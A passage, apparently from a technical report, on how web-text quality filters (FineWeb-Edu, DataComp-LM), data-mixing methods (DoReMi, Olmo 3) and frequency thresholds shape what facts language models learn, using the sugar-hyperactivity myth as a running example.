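| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Hugging Face tried to keep technical writing from dominating, but training on the filtered data made models better at predicting research papers. The filter probably removed so much casual text that the rest was closer to academic prose, even if few of the pages were academic. The documentation lists a bias towards academic-looking content as a possible flaw.

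At the other end, perplexity roughly doubled for tweets in general and rose most for African American English. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier research that such classifiers can remove good text because it uses dialect or colloquial language. This filter would put a nurse or a mechanic who writes informally at a disadvantage, whatever they know.

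The table is mildly encouraging about how popular belief is weighed against specialist consensus, because specialists set out their findings in research papers, while Reddit is one of the places where people swap stories about their children. But a model could become very good at predicting how nutrition articles sound without changing its answer about sugar.

### The same facts in encyclopaedic prose

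Good writing and good information often go together, so a filter that rewarded only style could look as if it rewarded content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, separated the two by changing the style and keeping the content. They had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told the model to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within about 10% of the original length. Then they ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on both versions.

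The mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Mean scores from two classifiers by the chip company NVIDIA rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. One was trained on the same pages as Hugging Face's classifier but with different annotations, according to NVIDIA's *classifiers.fineweb_edu*, so the preference for encyclopaedic prose doesn't seem to be specific to Llama's grading.

A rise of 0.3 matters most for pages near the cut-off. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz say in their abstract that the FineWeb-Edu classifier would reverse its decision for approximately 7% of documents, but in the body of the paper they give 6% for that classifier and just over 7% for one of the NVIDIA classifiers. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of the text. If everyone on the web wrote like an encyclopaedia, FineWeb-Edu would grow by roughly two-thirds without containing any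 new information.

One example is a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it, which scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which contains the phrase "a user recently prepared a cup of tea", scored 2.76, which rounds up to a passing score. Rewriting a post that invited readers to reply in haiku raised its score from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a lesson on binary code, already written for teachers, hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

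The pair sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas and sampled 20,000 from each. In all 26, the rewritten versions scored higher on average than the originals. In books and literature, nearly three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the originals' median.

Some of this increase is legitimate, because Hugging Face's prompt awards points for coherence and clear writing, and a tidied page may be easier to teach from. The experiment also had no comparison with pages that Qwen had rewritten in another style, such as a friendly conversational tone, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from Wikipedia's style and how much from polishing by a language model. Qwen must also have introduced some errors, as the researchers acknowledge, but neither those errors nor the other caveats explain why a tea review should count as school material.

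To find out where the problem starts, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave the same grading instructions to master's students in a language-processing course. Three students graded each of 100 documents, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a successor to the model Hugging Face had used. The researchers conclude that much of the problem comes from Llama's grades, which the small classifier learned to copy.

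The figure of 0.77 can't be applied to the whole web. The researchers picked documents whose scores had changed most in the rewriting, and spread them evenly over Llama's grades. High grades are rare in a random sample, so this sample has unusually many of them, and some will be high by mistake. Students would grade those pages lower even if Llama didn't generally grade generously. Another limitation is that the students weren't schoolteachers.

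### Myths in textbook prose, expertise in chat

Nobody has counted popular and specialist claims before and after this filter, so the two kinds of error described next are inferences from how it grades.

Popular claims written in textbook prose will probably pass the filter. A worksheet on healthy eating can be coherent, easy to follow and on the curriculum, and may include exercises, even if it contains the false claim that sugar makes children hyperactive. The shift towards pages on education and teaching could make this problem worse, since teaching materials presumably contain some of the misconceptions teachers hold.

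Informal writing by specialists would probably fail the filter. A paediatrician's forum post explaining the blinded trials to a worried parent, with typos and an anecdote, gives better information than the worksheet, but the filter mostly rejects writing in that form. Researchers' arguments on a mailing list would also score badly, and would lose further points for complexity.

Which error matters more depends on how often each side writes in textbook prose. In the invented crawl from before, 9,000 pages assert the sugar belief and 1,000 deny it. Suppose the filter keeps 40% of pages in textbook prose and 2% of the rest. If half of the denials but only a tenth of the assertions are in textbook prose, the filter keeps 210 denials and 522 assertions, and the ratio of assertions to denials falls from 9 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. If a tenth of the pages on each side are in textbook prose, the filter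 removes 94% of all pages but the ratio stays at 9 to 1.

The first case is probably closer to the truth for many scientific questions, since people who know the research tend to write more formally than people who don't. The filter would then help specialist consensus by accident, though it would help least with misconceptions that already appear in lesson plans. Hugging Face has published both the classifier and Llama's grades, so someone could check this by collecting pages for and against a few dozen such claims, scoring them all, and comparing how many on each side reach the cut-off.

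## DataComp-LM: explanations for laypeople as the standard of quality

OpenAI and Hugging Face tested their filters on different models, so their results don't show whether encyclopaedic prose or classroom usefulness is the better standard for choosing training data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a testbed for such comparisons. Its best filter used a third standard, favouring pages that resembled answers to people's questions. Many of the answers it learned from had been selected by Reddit users' votes.

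### A fixed recipe with changing data

DataComp-LM participants all start from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens, drawn from Common Crawl pages collected up to the end of 2022. The team left out later pages to avoid large amounts of text written by language models. Participants filter the pool, then train a model with a prescribed design and settings at one of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each comparison is therefore a data ablation. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly study the variation between repeated runs, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little.

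Their main measure, CORE, averages 22 tasks that give fairly steady results even for small models. They include school science, common sense, reading comprehension and quiz questions. Each task's accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1:

**centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)**

A model that answers 40% of four-option questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%, scores 0.2, which the tables show as 20. DataComp-LM reports MMLU separately as plain accuracy, so an MMLU score of 25 is no better than guessing.

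Results from small models carried over fairly well to larger ones. Across ten datasets, scores for models with 1.4 billion parameters correlated strongly with scores for models with 6.9 billion (r = 0.96).

### Answers that readers voted for

The winning filter uses fastText, a simple, very fast classifier that works from the words on a page and, in this version, pairs of neighbouring words. Its training data consisted of 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages for contrast.

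Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training assistants, based partly on the output of OpenAI's models. The rest came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask questions such as how jellyfish function without brains. The paper *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) describes the forum's answers as self-contained and written so that a five-year-old could follow them. Li and colleagues paired each question with its highest-scoring answer, or the longest if answers tied. They kept only pairs in which the question had at least three comments and the answer scored at least five.

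These votes are more informative than the ones behind GPT-3's filter. A Reddit user who voted for a link might only have found it funny, whereas voters on ELI5 are choosing between answers to the same question. But most of them are laypeople, and someone who needs a subject explained is poorly equipped to notice a mistake in the explanation.

The answers train the classifier but don't enter the language model's training data by this route. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the reference set as mostly instructions, questions and answers, unlike the prose of encyclopaedias and books. The DataComp-LM team kept the top-scoring 10% of pages and called the result DCLM-Baseline.

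### Wikipedia did worse than no classifier

Li and colleagues compared four reference sets by training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from each filtered dataset. The last row below is from a run with the same training settings that used only rule-based filters and deduplication, without a classifier.

| Reference set | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
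| Approximation of GPT-3's mix | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

The new reference set beat GPT-3's by 3.5 points on CORE. All three conventional sets led to lower scores than using no classifier. Choosing the tenth of the web that most resembled Wikipedia lowered the model's score by 2.6 points.

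The MMLU scores in this table are too close to guessing to be very informative. With a higher learning rate, which suited the models better, the new filter raised MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3 and CORE from 39.7 to 44.1. The strict cut-off also helped, since keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered CORE from 41.0 to 38.7.

The comparison treats OpenHermes and ELI5 as one set, so it can't show how much of the gain came from Reddit's voters and how much from text written for assistants. The Allen Institute still used the classifier to filter data for its OLMo 2 models, and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes experiments with the same two sources.

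### Popular websites and curated sources

Li and colleagues also tried a more literal measure of popularity. PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, gives a website a high score if many other sites link to it, especially high-scoring ones. At 1.4 billion parameters, keeping the top 20% by PageRank gave a CORE score of 26.1, compared with 27.5 for the unfiltered baseline and 30.2 for the fastText filter.

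The least-linked sites were no better. DataComp-LM divided the pages into five bands by PageRank, and every band scored between 26.1 and 27.3, while a random sample from all five scored 27.8. One possible reason is that each band had less variety than the full set. The PageRank scores also applied to entire hosts, so a newspaper's horoscope ranked as high as its medical reporting. Link popularity was a poor guide to useful training data in this experiment, but DataComp-LM did not test whether popular sites were less accurate.

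In another experiment, the team replaced a third of the web text with curated sources: Wikipedia, books, scientific preprints, code and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

| Web data (1.4 billion parameters) | CORE, web only | CORE with curated sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama's web portion | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

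The curated text improved the three weaker datasets but lowered the filtered one's score by 1.2 points. Li and colleagues then ran several curated sources through their classifier and added only the parts it rated highest. Scores still fell, by 0.2 points for preprints, 0.7 for Wikipedia, 1.1 for books and 1.7 for code. The loss for preprints is small enough that it could be due to chance.

A developer who followed these results would leave out Wikipedia and scientific papers, which are probably the easiest places to find what specialists have concluded. But CORE gives little weight to specialist knowledge, so it can't show whether leaving them out would be a mistake.

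### Human judges and useful data

People might be able to recognise good text directly even if a classifier can't. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to judge 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model. Three people judged each document. They agreed with one another 71% of the time on average and were unanimous on 281 documents.

The team then measured how well various filters matched the majority verdicts. The measure was the chance that a filter scores a random "good" document above a random "bad" one, so guessing would give 50%. The best and worst fastText filters both got about 73%, although they produced models of very different ability. A filter that asked a language model whether each page was suitable matched people's verdicts better, at about 82%, but led to a CORE score of about 28.5, while several fastText filters passed 31. On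 most individual tasks, the team saw no relationship between a filter's agreement with people and the resulting score. The team suggests that human curators may choose text with too little variety.

This is evidence against relying on AI researchers' intuitions about training data, but the study didn't collect specialists' judgements of accuracy, so it provides no evidence against relying on those. The instructions covered whether a document was useful for the tests and for everyday requests, and whether it contained harmful content, but not whether it was correct. The sample "good" documents were a recipe for five-spice noodles and an article on the pros and cons of buying a travel guide, and the "bad" ones were a notice for a telephone prayer line and an advertisement for a radio show about 1980s rock.

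### Pages that look like exam questions

Most of the tests, like the reference set, consist of questions with short answers. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the classifier favours test-like text. They wrote out 35 items from three benchmarks with their solutions, mixed them with 99,965 ordinary web documents, and ranked all 100,000 with four classifiers.

The DataComp-LM classifier put every item from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked these items high, but less consistently. Godey and colleagues' own classifier did not raise their rank much. They had trained it on a language model's ratings of general quality, and factual accuracy was one of the criteria in the rating instructions.

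Such a preference could inflate scores in two ways. One is leakage, where the web pages include the test questions. If DataComp-LM's filter, which keeps the top 10% of pages, kept all the leaked questions, their share of the training data would rise tenfold. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which includes DCLM-Baseline, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Some of the matches were stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?".

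Leakage doesn't seem to explain DataComp-LM's results. Li and colleagues removed passages from their training data that matched MMLU questions and answer options, then retrained the model, and its MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. Their search would have missed reworded questions, but if copying had a large effect, removing the matches should have lowered the score at least a little.

The second possibility is that the model learned the form of a test. Training on millions of pages where a direct answer follows a question gives a model practice at the benchmarks' task, whether or not it learns more facts. One of Li and colleagues' own checks may support this. Their model beat one trained on FineWeb-Edu by close to ten points when they scored MMLU by the letter a model chose, but the two did about equally well when they scored it by the probability the model gave to each full answer. Familiarity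 with lettered options could explain the difference, but so could a weakness in the second scoring method, which also gave similar scores to several stronger models that differed clearly on the first.

### News articles at the bottom

The same preference for questions and answers also makes the classifier misjudge some pages. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the classifier with DataComp-LM's choice of good and bad examples. They found that many pages that scored 100% were nonsense, while many that scored 0% were well written and resembled news articles, including one that listed companies' donations during the Covid-19 pandemic.

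Seo and colleagues suggest that news is common in the random web pages but rare in the reference set, so the classifier learned to associate the style of news with bad text. They think the nonsense passed because OpenHermes contains a lot of code and mathematics, and a small classifier can't tell meaningful symbols from a jumble. They were promoting a rival filter and don't say how common either error was, but learning an irrelevant feature is a known fault of such classifiers. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a classifier trained on another set of assistants' answers scored shorter texts higher because those answers were shorter than web pages.

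GPT-3's filter favoured journalism, so the two reference sets have opposite effects on news, one of the main ways research reaches the public. A filter that drops news would lose reporters' accounts of the blinded sugar trials as well as their Halloween articles about sugar making children hyperactive.

### Whether the popular answer is the accurate one

An explanation in lay words can convey specialist knowledge. "Researchers gave some children sugar and others sweetener, didn't tell anyone which was which, and couldn't see a difference" is a fair account of the trials, and a filter trained on ELI5 would probably score it highly. A paediatrician's forum reply is more likely to pass this filter than the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which would probably reject it. But so is a confident reply that sugar gives children a burst of energy they have to run off, which is just as simple and seems to explain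 what parents see.

There is little evidence about which kind of reply wins the votes. Fan, Jernite and colleagues checked 500 top-voted answers against web pages and judged that 94.5% fully addressed the question. But the web pages contained a complete answer for only 65% of the questions, and a web page can repeat the same misconception as the answer. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports that its judges, mostly computer science students, often didn't know the subjects and thought specialists would assess correctness better.

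Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired people with degrees in the relevant fields. Shown two Reddit answers to the same question, mostly from ELI5, these experts preferred the one with more votes 62.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if votes were unrelated to their judgement. The figure was 80% in history and 77% in biology, but 50% in physics and 40% in computing. With only 65 pairs of answers across seven fields, the differences between fields could easily be due to chance. The experts were also choosing the better answer overall, often based on how easy it was to understand.

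In a second comparison, the same experts preferred answers from a GPT-3 model to highly voted human ones 61.8% of the time. One human answer attributed baldness to a growing skull that tightens the tissue over the top of the head, and the expert marked it down for offering a single theory that might not be accurate. If the preference for model answers holds more widely, the half of the reference set drawn from OpenHermes may be no less accurate than the half that people voted for.

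Simple explanations carry their own risk, because short answers drop qualifications first. *ELI-Why* (2025) found in a small case study that a model's explanations tended to be too simple for educated readers when ELI5 had a very similar question. The paper suggests that the training data may be the cause but does not test this.

None of this work measures the accuracy of the web pages the classifier keeps, or counts how many support a popular belief that specialists reject. DataComp-LM's full set of 53 tasks includes 219 questions on telling popular misconceptions from the truth, but they are not part of CORE, and a ten-point improvement on them would raise the average of all 53 tasks by only 0.2 points.

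## Giving reference sources more weight, and how much is enough to teach a fact

After filtering the web, developers must also decide how often to show the model other sources, including the encyclopaedias and journals where specialists' conclusions are easiest to find. GPT-3's developers weighted sources by their own judgement of quality. DataComp-LM found that adding such sources to well-filtered web text slightly lowered test scores. Other researchers have chosen the weights by experiment, and one team has measured how large a source's share of the training data must be before a model learns the facts in it.

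### What a model loses without a source

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For nine of them, the team removed one group of sources from The Pile, an open corpus of 22 sources. The team then gave each model the same further training in answering questions and compared it with a model trained on the full corpus. The table shows how scores changed for six of the nine, both on average across 27 sets of questions and on two kinds of specialist question.

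| Source removed | Share of the text | All questions | Biomedical | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −4.6 | −5.9 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 15% | −1.2 | −5.8 | −1.5 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | −0.9 | +2.2 |

Removing ordinary web pages hurt performance most, even on academic questions, whereas removing academic papers seemed to help. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the web and books cover so many subjects that much academic information remains without the papers. They add that the questions required no more scientific rigour than Wikipedia offers. But the model did worse on biomedical questions without PubMed than without Common Crawl, although Common Crawl is nearly twice as large.

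The groups differ so much in size that the table can't rank them by value per page, and the smaller changes, such as Wikipedia's, may well be due to chance. Still, the table suggests that a specialist source matters most where the web is a poor substitute for it. The same study found that the quality classifier Google used for its GLaM and PaLM models rated PubMed and academic text low. A developer who ran that filter over journals as well as web pages could lose much of the specialist text before setting any weights.

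### DoReMi: weights from prediction errors

Removing sources one at a time shows which ones matter, but it doesn't give a developer a set of weights. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, proposed a way to calculate them without any test questions:

1. Train a small reference model on the sources in their default proportions. Its losses indicate how predictable each source is.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, and keep adjusting the weights as it learns. Sources on which the proxy lags furthest behind the reference model gain weight.
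3. Average the weights over the whole of the proxy's training, and train the large model on a mixture with those averages.

The lag is called the excess loss:

**excess loss of a source = average over its tokens of [(−log p of the proxy) − (−log p of the reference)]**

Here p is the probability each model gave to the token that actually came next. When updating the weights, the method counts negative differences as zero. It multiplies each source's weight by e raised to its excess loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. (It also mixes in a tiny equal share for every source, so none disappears.)

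Suppose the reference model's losses are 2.0 on medical papers and 2.6 on web pages, and the proxy's losses are 2.1 and 3.2. The excess losses are 0.1 and 0.6, so the method multiplies the weights by 1.11 and 1.82. If the two sources started with equal weights, web pages would now have 62% of their combined weight. The method favours text that a model can learn but the proxy hasn't learned yet. Text that is easy for both models, or too unpredictable for either to learn, loses weight.

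On The Pile, DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61%. It cut Wikipedia from 9% to 7%, and the combined share of three collections of scientific papers (PubMed Central, PubMed abstracts and a preprint archive) from 30% to 2%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the new weights scored 6.5 points higher on average across five tests, mainly of general knowledge and reading. It also predicted every source better, including the scientific papers it rarely saw. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, which leaves more training for the text in between. But the weights depend on the proxy model, and when it had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, the largest increase went to pages linked from Reddit.

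Like the ordinary training loss, the excess loss measures prediction, not accuracy, so better prediction of medical papers doesn't show that a model has retained their findings.

### Weights by topic and format

Most training text now comes from the web, so developers have started to set weights within it. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each. The formats included academic writing, personal blogs and tutorials. They trained 512 models of 50 million parameters each on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the mixture, and used it to search for the mixture with the best predicted performance. They capped each category at 6.5 times its natural share.

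For MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the search favoured science and technology, history and health, along with academic writing and question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it favoured home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and tutorials. A mixture aimed at both tests raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%. The FineWeb-Edu filter alone reached 54.2%, and combining it with the mixture reached 56.2%.

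Wettig and colleagues also matched the proportions of topics and formats in FineWeb-Edu's selection but chose pages at random within each category. This gave 84% of the filter's average gain in test scores, so most of that gain seems to come from changing the mix of subjects and genres. The same method gave only 35% of the gain from DataComp-LM's filter.

Topic weights can do little to favour specialist consensus on a question like sugar, because both sides fall under the same topic. The health category combines medicine and nutritional science with wellness, so giving it more weight adds both clinic pages and wellness blogs. Format weights separate the two sides better, since giving academic writing more weight doesn't add blogs. But the exam-oriented mixture also favoured question-and-answer forums, where either claim might appear. Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that their categories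 don't capture factual errors.

*Olmo 3* used the same topics to set the weights for a full-scale model. It trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures, predicted the loss on each test task, and chose the mixture with the lowest average predicted loss in which no category appeared more than about four to seven times. Within the web text, this greatly increased the share of science, mathematics, technology and software development. The table below gives the final weights by source. The second and fourth columns are calculated from the published token counts.

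| Source | Share of available text | Share of the mix | Times shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Code and mathematics gained the most weight, while Wikipedia gained none. GPT-3's developers, by contrast, had trained their model on Wikipedia more than three times over. The Olmo team says that small sources, even valuable ones, may have little effect in pretraining and are better saved for midtraining, a shorter stage that follows it.

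In one example of how the team repeats high-scoring web pages, the top 5% appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. A top-scoring page would then appear about ten times as often as the average Wikipedia article. The classifier was trained to favour text like the Reddit explanations and assistant-style answers used for DataComp-LM's classifier, plus two collections of conversations with chatbots. This mixture may therefore give the most weight to pages that explain things plainly, whether or not they come from a recognised authority.

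### Invented biographies and the critical share

None of these experiments measured whether a model had learned particular facts from a source. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *NanoKnow*, did so in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They used invented people, so that a model could learn about them only from the source being tested. A program gave each of 320,000 people a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, then wrote these facts out as a five-sentence biography, varying the wording and order each time it appeared in training.

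The team mixed the biographies with text from FineWeb-Edu and trained models on 32 billion tokens. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the fact as learned only if the model continued with exactly the right answer. These are the results for a model with 70 million parameters, averaged over three runs:

| Biographies' share of the training text | Facts recalled |
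|---|---|
| 10%, 15% or 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would also get about 0.4%, so the model had learned nothing about these people at shares up to 20%. The change was more abrupt in a model with 410 million parameters trained on four times as many biographies. It scored no better than chance at a 30% share but recalled about 80% of the facts at 40%. Recall jumped in the same way when the team held the share fixed and made the model larger.

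Training for longer barely helped. With the share at 20%, the team extended the 70-million-parameter model's training to 512 billion tokens. By then it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times, but its recall was still close to zero. This qualifies the exposure formula, which counts how many times a claim appears in training. A high count can have little effect if the claim is too rare relative to the rest of the text, so a better measure is frequency, the number of appearances per token of training.

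A 20% share is far larger than Wikipedia's 0.04%, but the model was tiny and had 1.6 million separate facts to learn. The critical share depends on how many facts it has to cover.

### Where limited capacity goes

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by the model's limited capacity, which earlier work put at around two bits of knowledge per parameter. Training pushes the model to use that capacity wherever it reduces the loss most. If the biographies' share of the text is r, and each fact makes up a fraction p of the biographies, storing the facts becomes worthwhile roughly when

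**r × p > (1 − r) × (loss saved on web text by one more bit of capacity)**

Web text gives diminishing returns because a model learns the most common patterns first, such as grammar, and then rarer ones. A small model fills its capacity with web patterns that are more useful to it than Gracie Howell's birthplace, so it doesn't learn where she was born. A larger model has capacity left when the remaining web patterns are rarer than her birthplace, so it learns that too. Since every biography appears equally often, models begin to store all of them at about the same size, and recall rises sharply at that size.

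If the loss on web text falls with capacity M in proportion to 1/M^α, as other research suggests it roughly does, the argument gives a power law:

**lowest frequency at which a fact is learned ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)**

To test it, the team made some of 10,000 biographies appear far more often than others and found the frequency at which each model's recall fell below 80%. Separate measurements of the loss on web text gave α = 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The observed exponent was 1.152, which implies that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

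The evidence from real-world knowledge is less precise. Gu and colleagues tested three families of open models on 14,000 questions about the subjects of Wikipedia articles. They couldn't count how often each fact appeared in the training data, so they used the articles' page views as a substitute. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects. The popularity threshold fell approximately as a power of model size, but at a different rate in each family.

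### Teaching fewer facts, or shorter ones

The theory suggests two ways to help a model learn from a small source without increasing the source's share of the training data. One is to randomly discard part of the source, so that each remaining fact appears more often. The team tried this on the 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million invented people, keeping the source's share at 20%.

| Biographies kept | Facts recalled |
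|---|---|
| All | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

The percentages appear to count all 1.28 million people, including those left out of the model's training data, since the score for a quarter of the biographies is just under 25%. If so, the model trained on that quarter learned nearly everything it was shown. Discarding 44% of the source raised the share of facts learned from almost none to two-fifths, but discarding 37.5% had little effect. The model's average score on five general tests was about one percentage point lower than that of a model trained on web text alone.

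The other remedy is to restate the facts in fewer words. The team tested this by further training an existing model on text that was one-tenth biographical, made up of the opening paragraphs of 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies and ten paraphrases of each. The model learned few facts from this mixture. The team then added compact entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation, while keeping the biographies and entries together at a tenth of the text. When the entries came to 10% of the original biographies' length, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many. Discarding half of the biographies instead of adding entries gave a fourfold gain.

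Both remedies work better for birth dates than for scientific findings. Random discarding is harmless when it doesn't matter which facts are lost, but a developer who discards half of a medical source may discard the only account of the sugar trials. Compression also removes qualifications. "Sugar: no effect on behaviour" is short and easy to repeat, but it overstates what the trials showed.

### Frequency and recall in ordinary training data

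Gu and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including one by Kandpal and colleagues from 2023, that found language models can do poorly on knowledge that rarely appears in their training data. Researchers can now check this against actual counts in open training corpora.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact, the study counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer. Across all the languages, the logarithm of this count correlated strongly with the probability of a correct answer (r = 0.93). The correlation was already strong after about 125 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the training examined.

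They also looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English this was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so a rule that always predicted success would do almost as well. The best thresholds in other languages ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic. The model sometimes answered correctly in another language because the fact appeared often in English. So frequency predicts recall well on average, but no particular number of documents guarantees it.

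In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in all 7.4 trillion tokens used to train Olmo 3. They then paired each item with every other item of the same type and asked two Olmo models which of the two was more popular. The larger model's rankings followed the counts slightly more closely (a rank correlation of 0.80) than Wikipedia page views did (0.76). For the rarest items, the figures were 0.31 and 0.10. The study tested judgments of popularity, not truth, but it is further evidence that models' answers reflect how often something appears in their training data.

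Both studies counted mentions, which don't separate support from rebuttal, so counts of this kind would be much less informative about a disputed claim.

### Why small experiments give the wrong weights

Developers usually choose weights through small experiments, which can mislead them about small sources. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with 117 million tokens of Wikipedia's best-rated articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.7 billion tokens, the best share for the Wikipedia articles was 15%. In an experiment one-sixteenth as long, the best share appeared to be 100%.

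The reason is repetition:

**times a source is shown = tokens in the run × the source's share ÷ tokens in the source**

A short training run on only the Wikipedia articles goes through them twice, while the full run would go through them 32 times, long after they had stopped being useful. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by also cutting the source to a sixteenth of its size in the short run, so that it too is repeated 32 times. This reduced the error to 10 points. With PubMed abstracts instead of Wikipedia, the same correction reduced the error from 70 points to 15.

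A developer can also avoid most of the problem by making a second, longer run and extrapolating from the two. This cut the Wikipedia error to 9 points but used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of 6%, and it made the problem worse for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. Zhou and colleagues defined the best share as the one that gave the lowest loss on other Wikipedia or PubMed text, so they didn't measure recall of facts or performance on anything else.

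*Olmix* (2026), a study of methods for setting weights, points out that most of them assume an unlimited supply of text. If code is 5% of the available data and a method gives it a weight of 40%, the developer may have to train on the same code eight times. *Olmix* recommends including a limit on repetition in the calculation, as the Olmo 3 team did.

Short runs can therefore exaggerate how much weight a small source deserves. Small models can instead hide its value, as Gu and colleagues warn. A team that tests a medical source on a model too small to store any of its facts will see no benefit and may leave the source out, although a larger model would have learned from it. The models used to set Olmo 3's mixture weights had only 30 million parameters. Tests on models that small could probably show that scientific text helps with science questions, but could hardly show whether one more article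 would teach a particular fact.

### A specialist claim in a small source

A finding stated in only one Wikipedia article would appear, on average, less than once in the nearly 6 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mixture. Showing Wikipedia ten times as often would raise that to about seven appearances. *NanoKnow* found much better recall at 51 documents, though in much smaller models. Giving one reference source more weight is therefore unlikely to teach a model a claim that appears nowhere else.

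Extra weight helps much more if many documents already state the claim. The result of the sugar trials appears in abstracts, textbooks, health agencies' pages and news reports, and doubling the weight of all academic text would double the contribution of every paper that reports it. A developer could also have a language model paraphrase chosen findings, but somebody would then have to decide which findings to choose. Weighting whole sources avoids that decision.

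The thresholds from the biographies can't be transferred directly to such a claim. An invented birthplace is arbitrary, so a model has to store it separately. A medical finding fits with other things the model has read about placebos or parents' expectations, so it may take less capacity to learn. Real sources also mix easy and difficult material, so Gu and colleagues expect less obvious jumps there, although they think individual facts still have thresholds. Their largest test of the jump used a model with 6.9 billion parameters and only 10,000 invented people, so extending the power law to today's largest models is a long extrapolation.

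FineWeb-Edu also contains nothing that contradicts the biographies, such as a different birthplace for Gracie Howell, and the theory assumes that the two sources contain no overlapping information. With sugar, the model is already learning an answer from the web text. A specialist source that appears often enough for the model to learn from it might replace that answer or only add a second one.

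## Deduplication in FineWeb: removing copies of text but not copies of a claim

Before developers decide how often to repeat a source, they usually delete most of the copies already in the crawl. This saves computing time and makes a model less likely to memorise pages word for word. But the programs that find copies compare wording, so they remove reprints of a statement and keep pages that express the same belief in different words. Hugging Face's experiments on FineWeb showed that deleting more copies can also make the training set worse.

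### How MinHash finds near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can reduce each document to a short code and look for identical codes. Near-copies, such as the same article with a different date or footer, require a measure of similarity:

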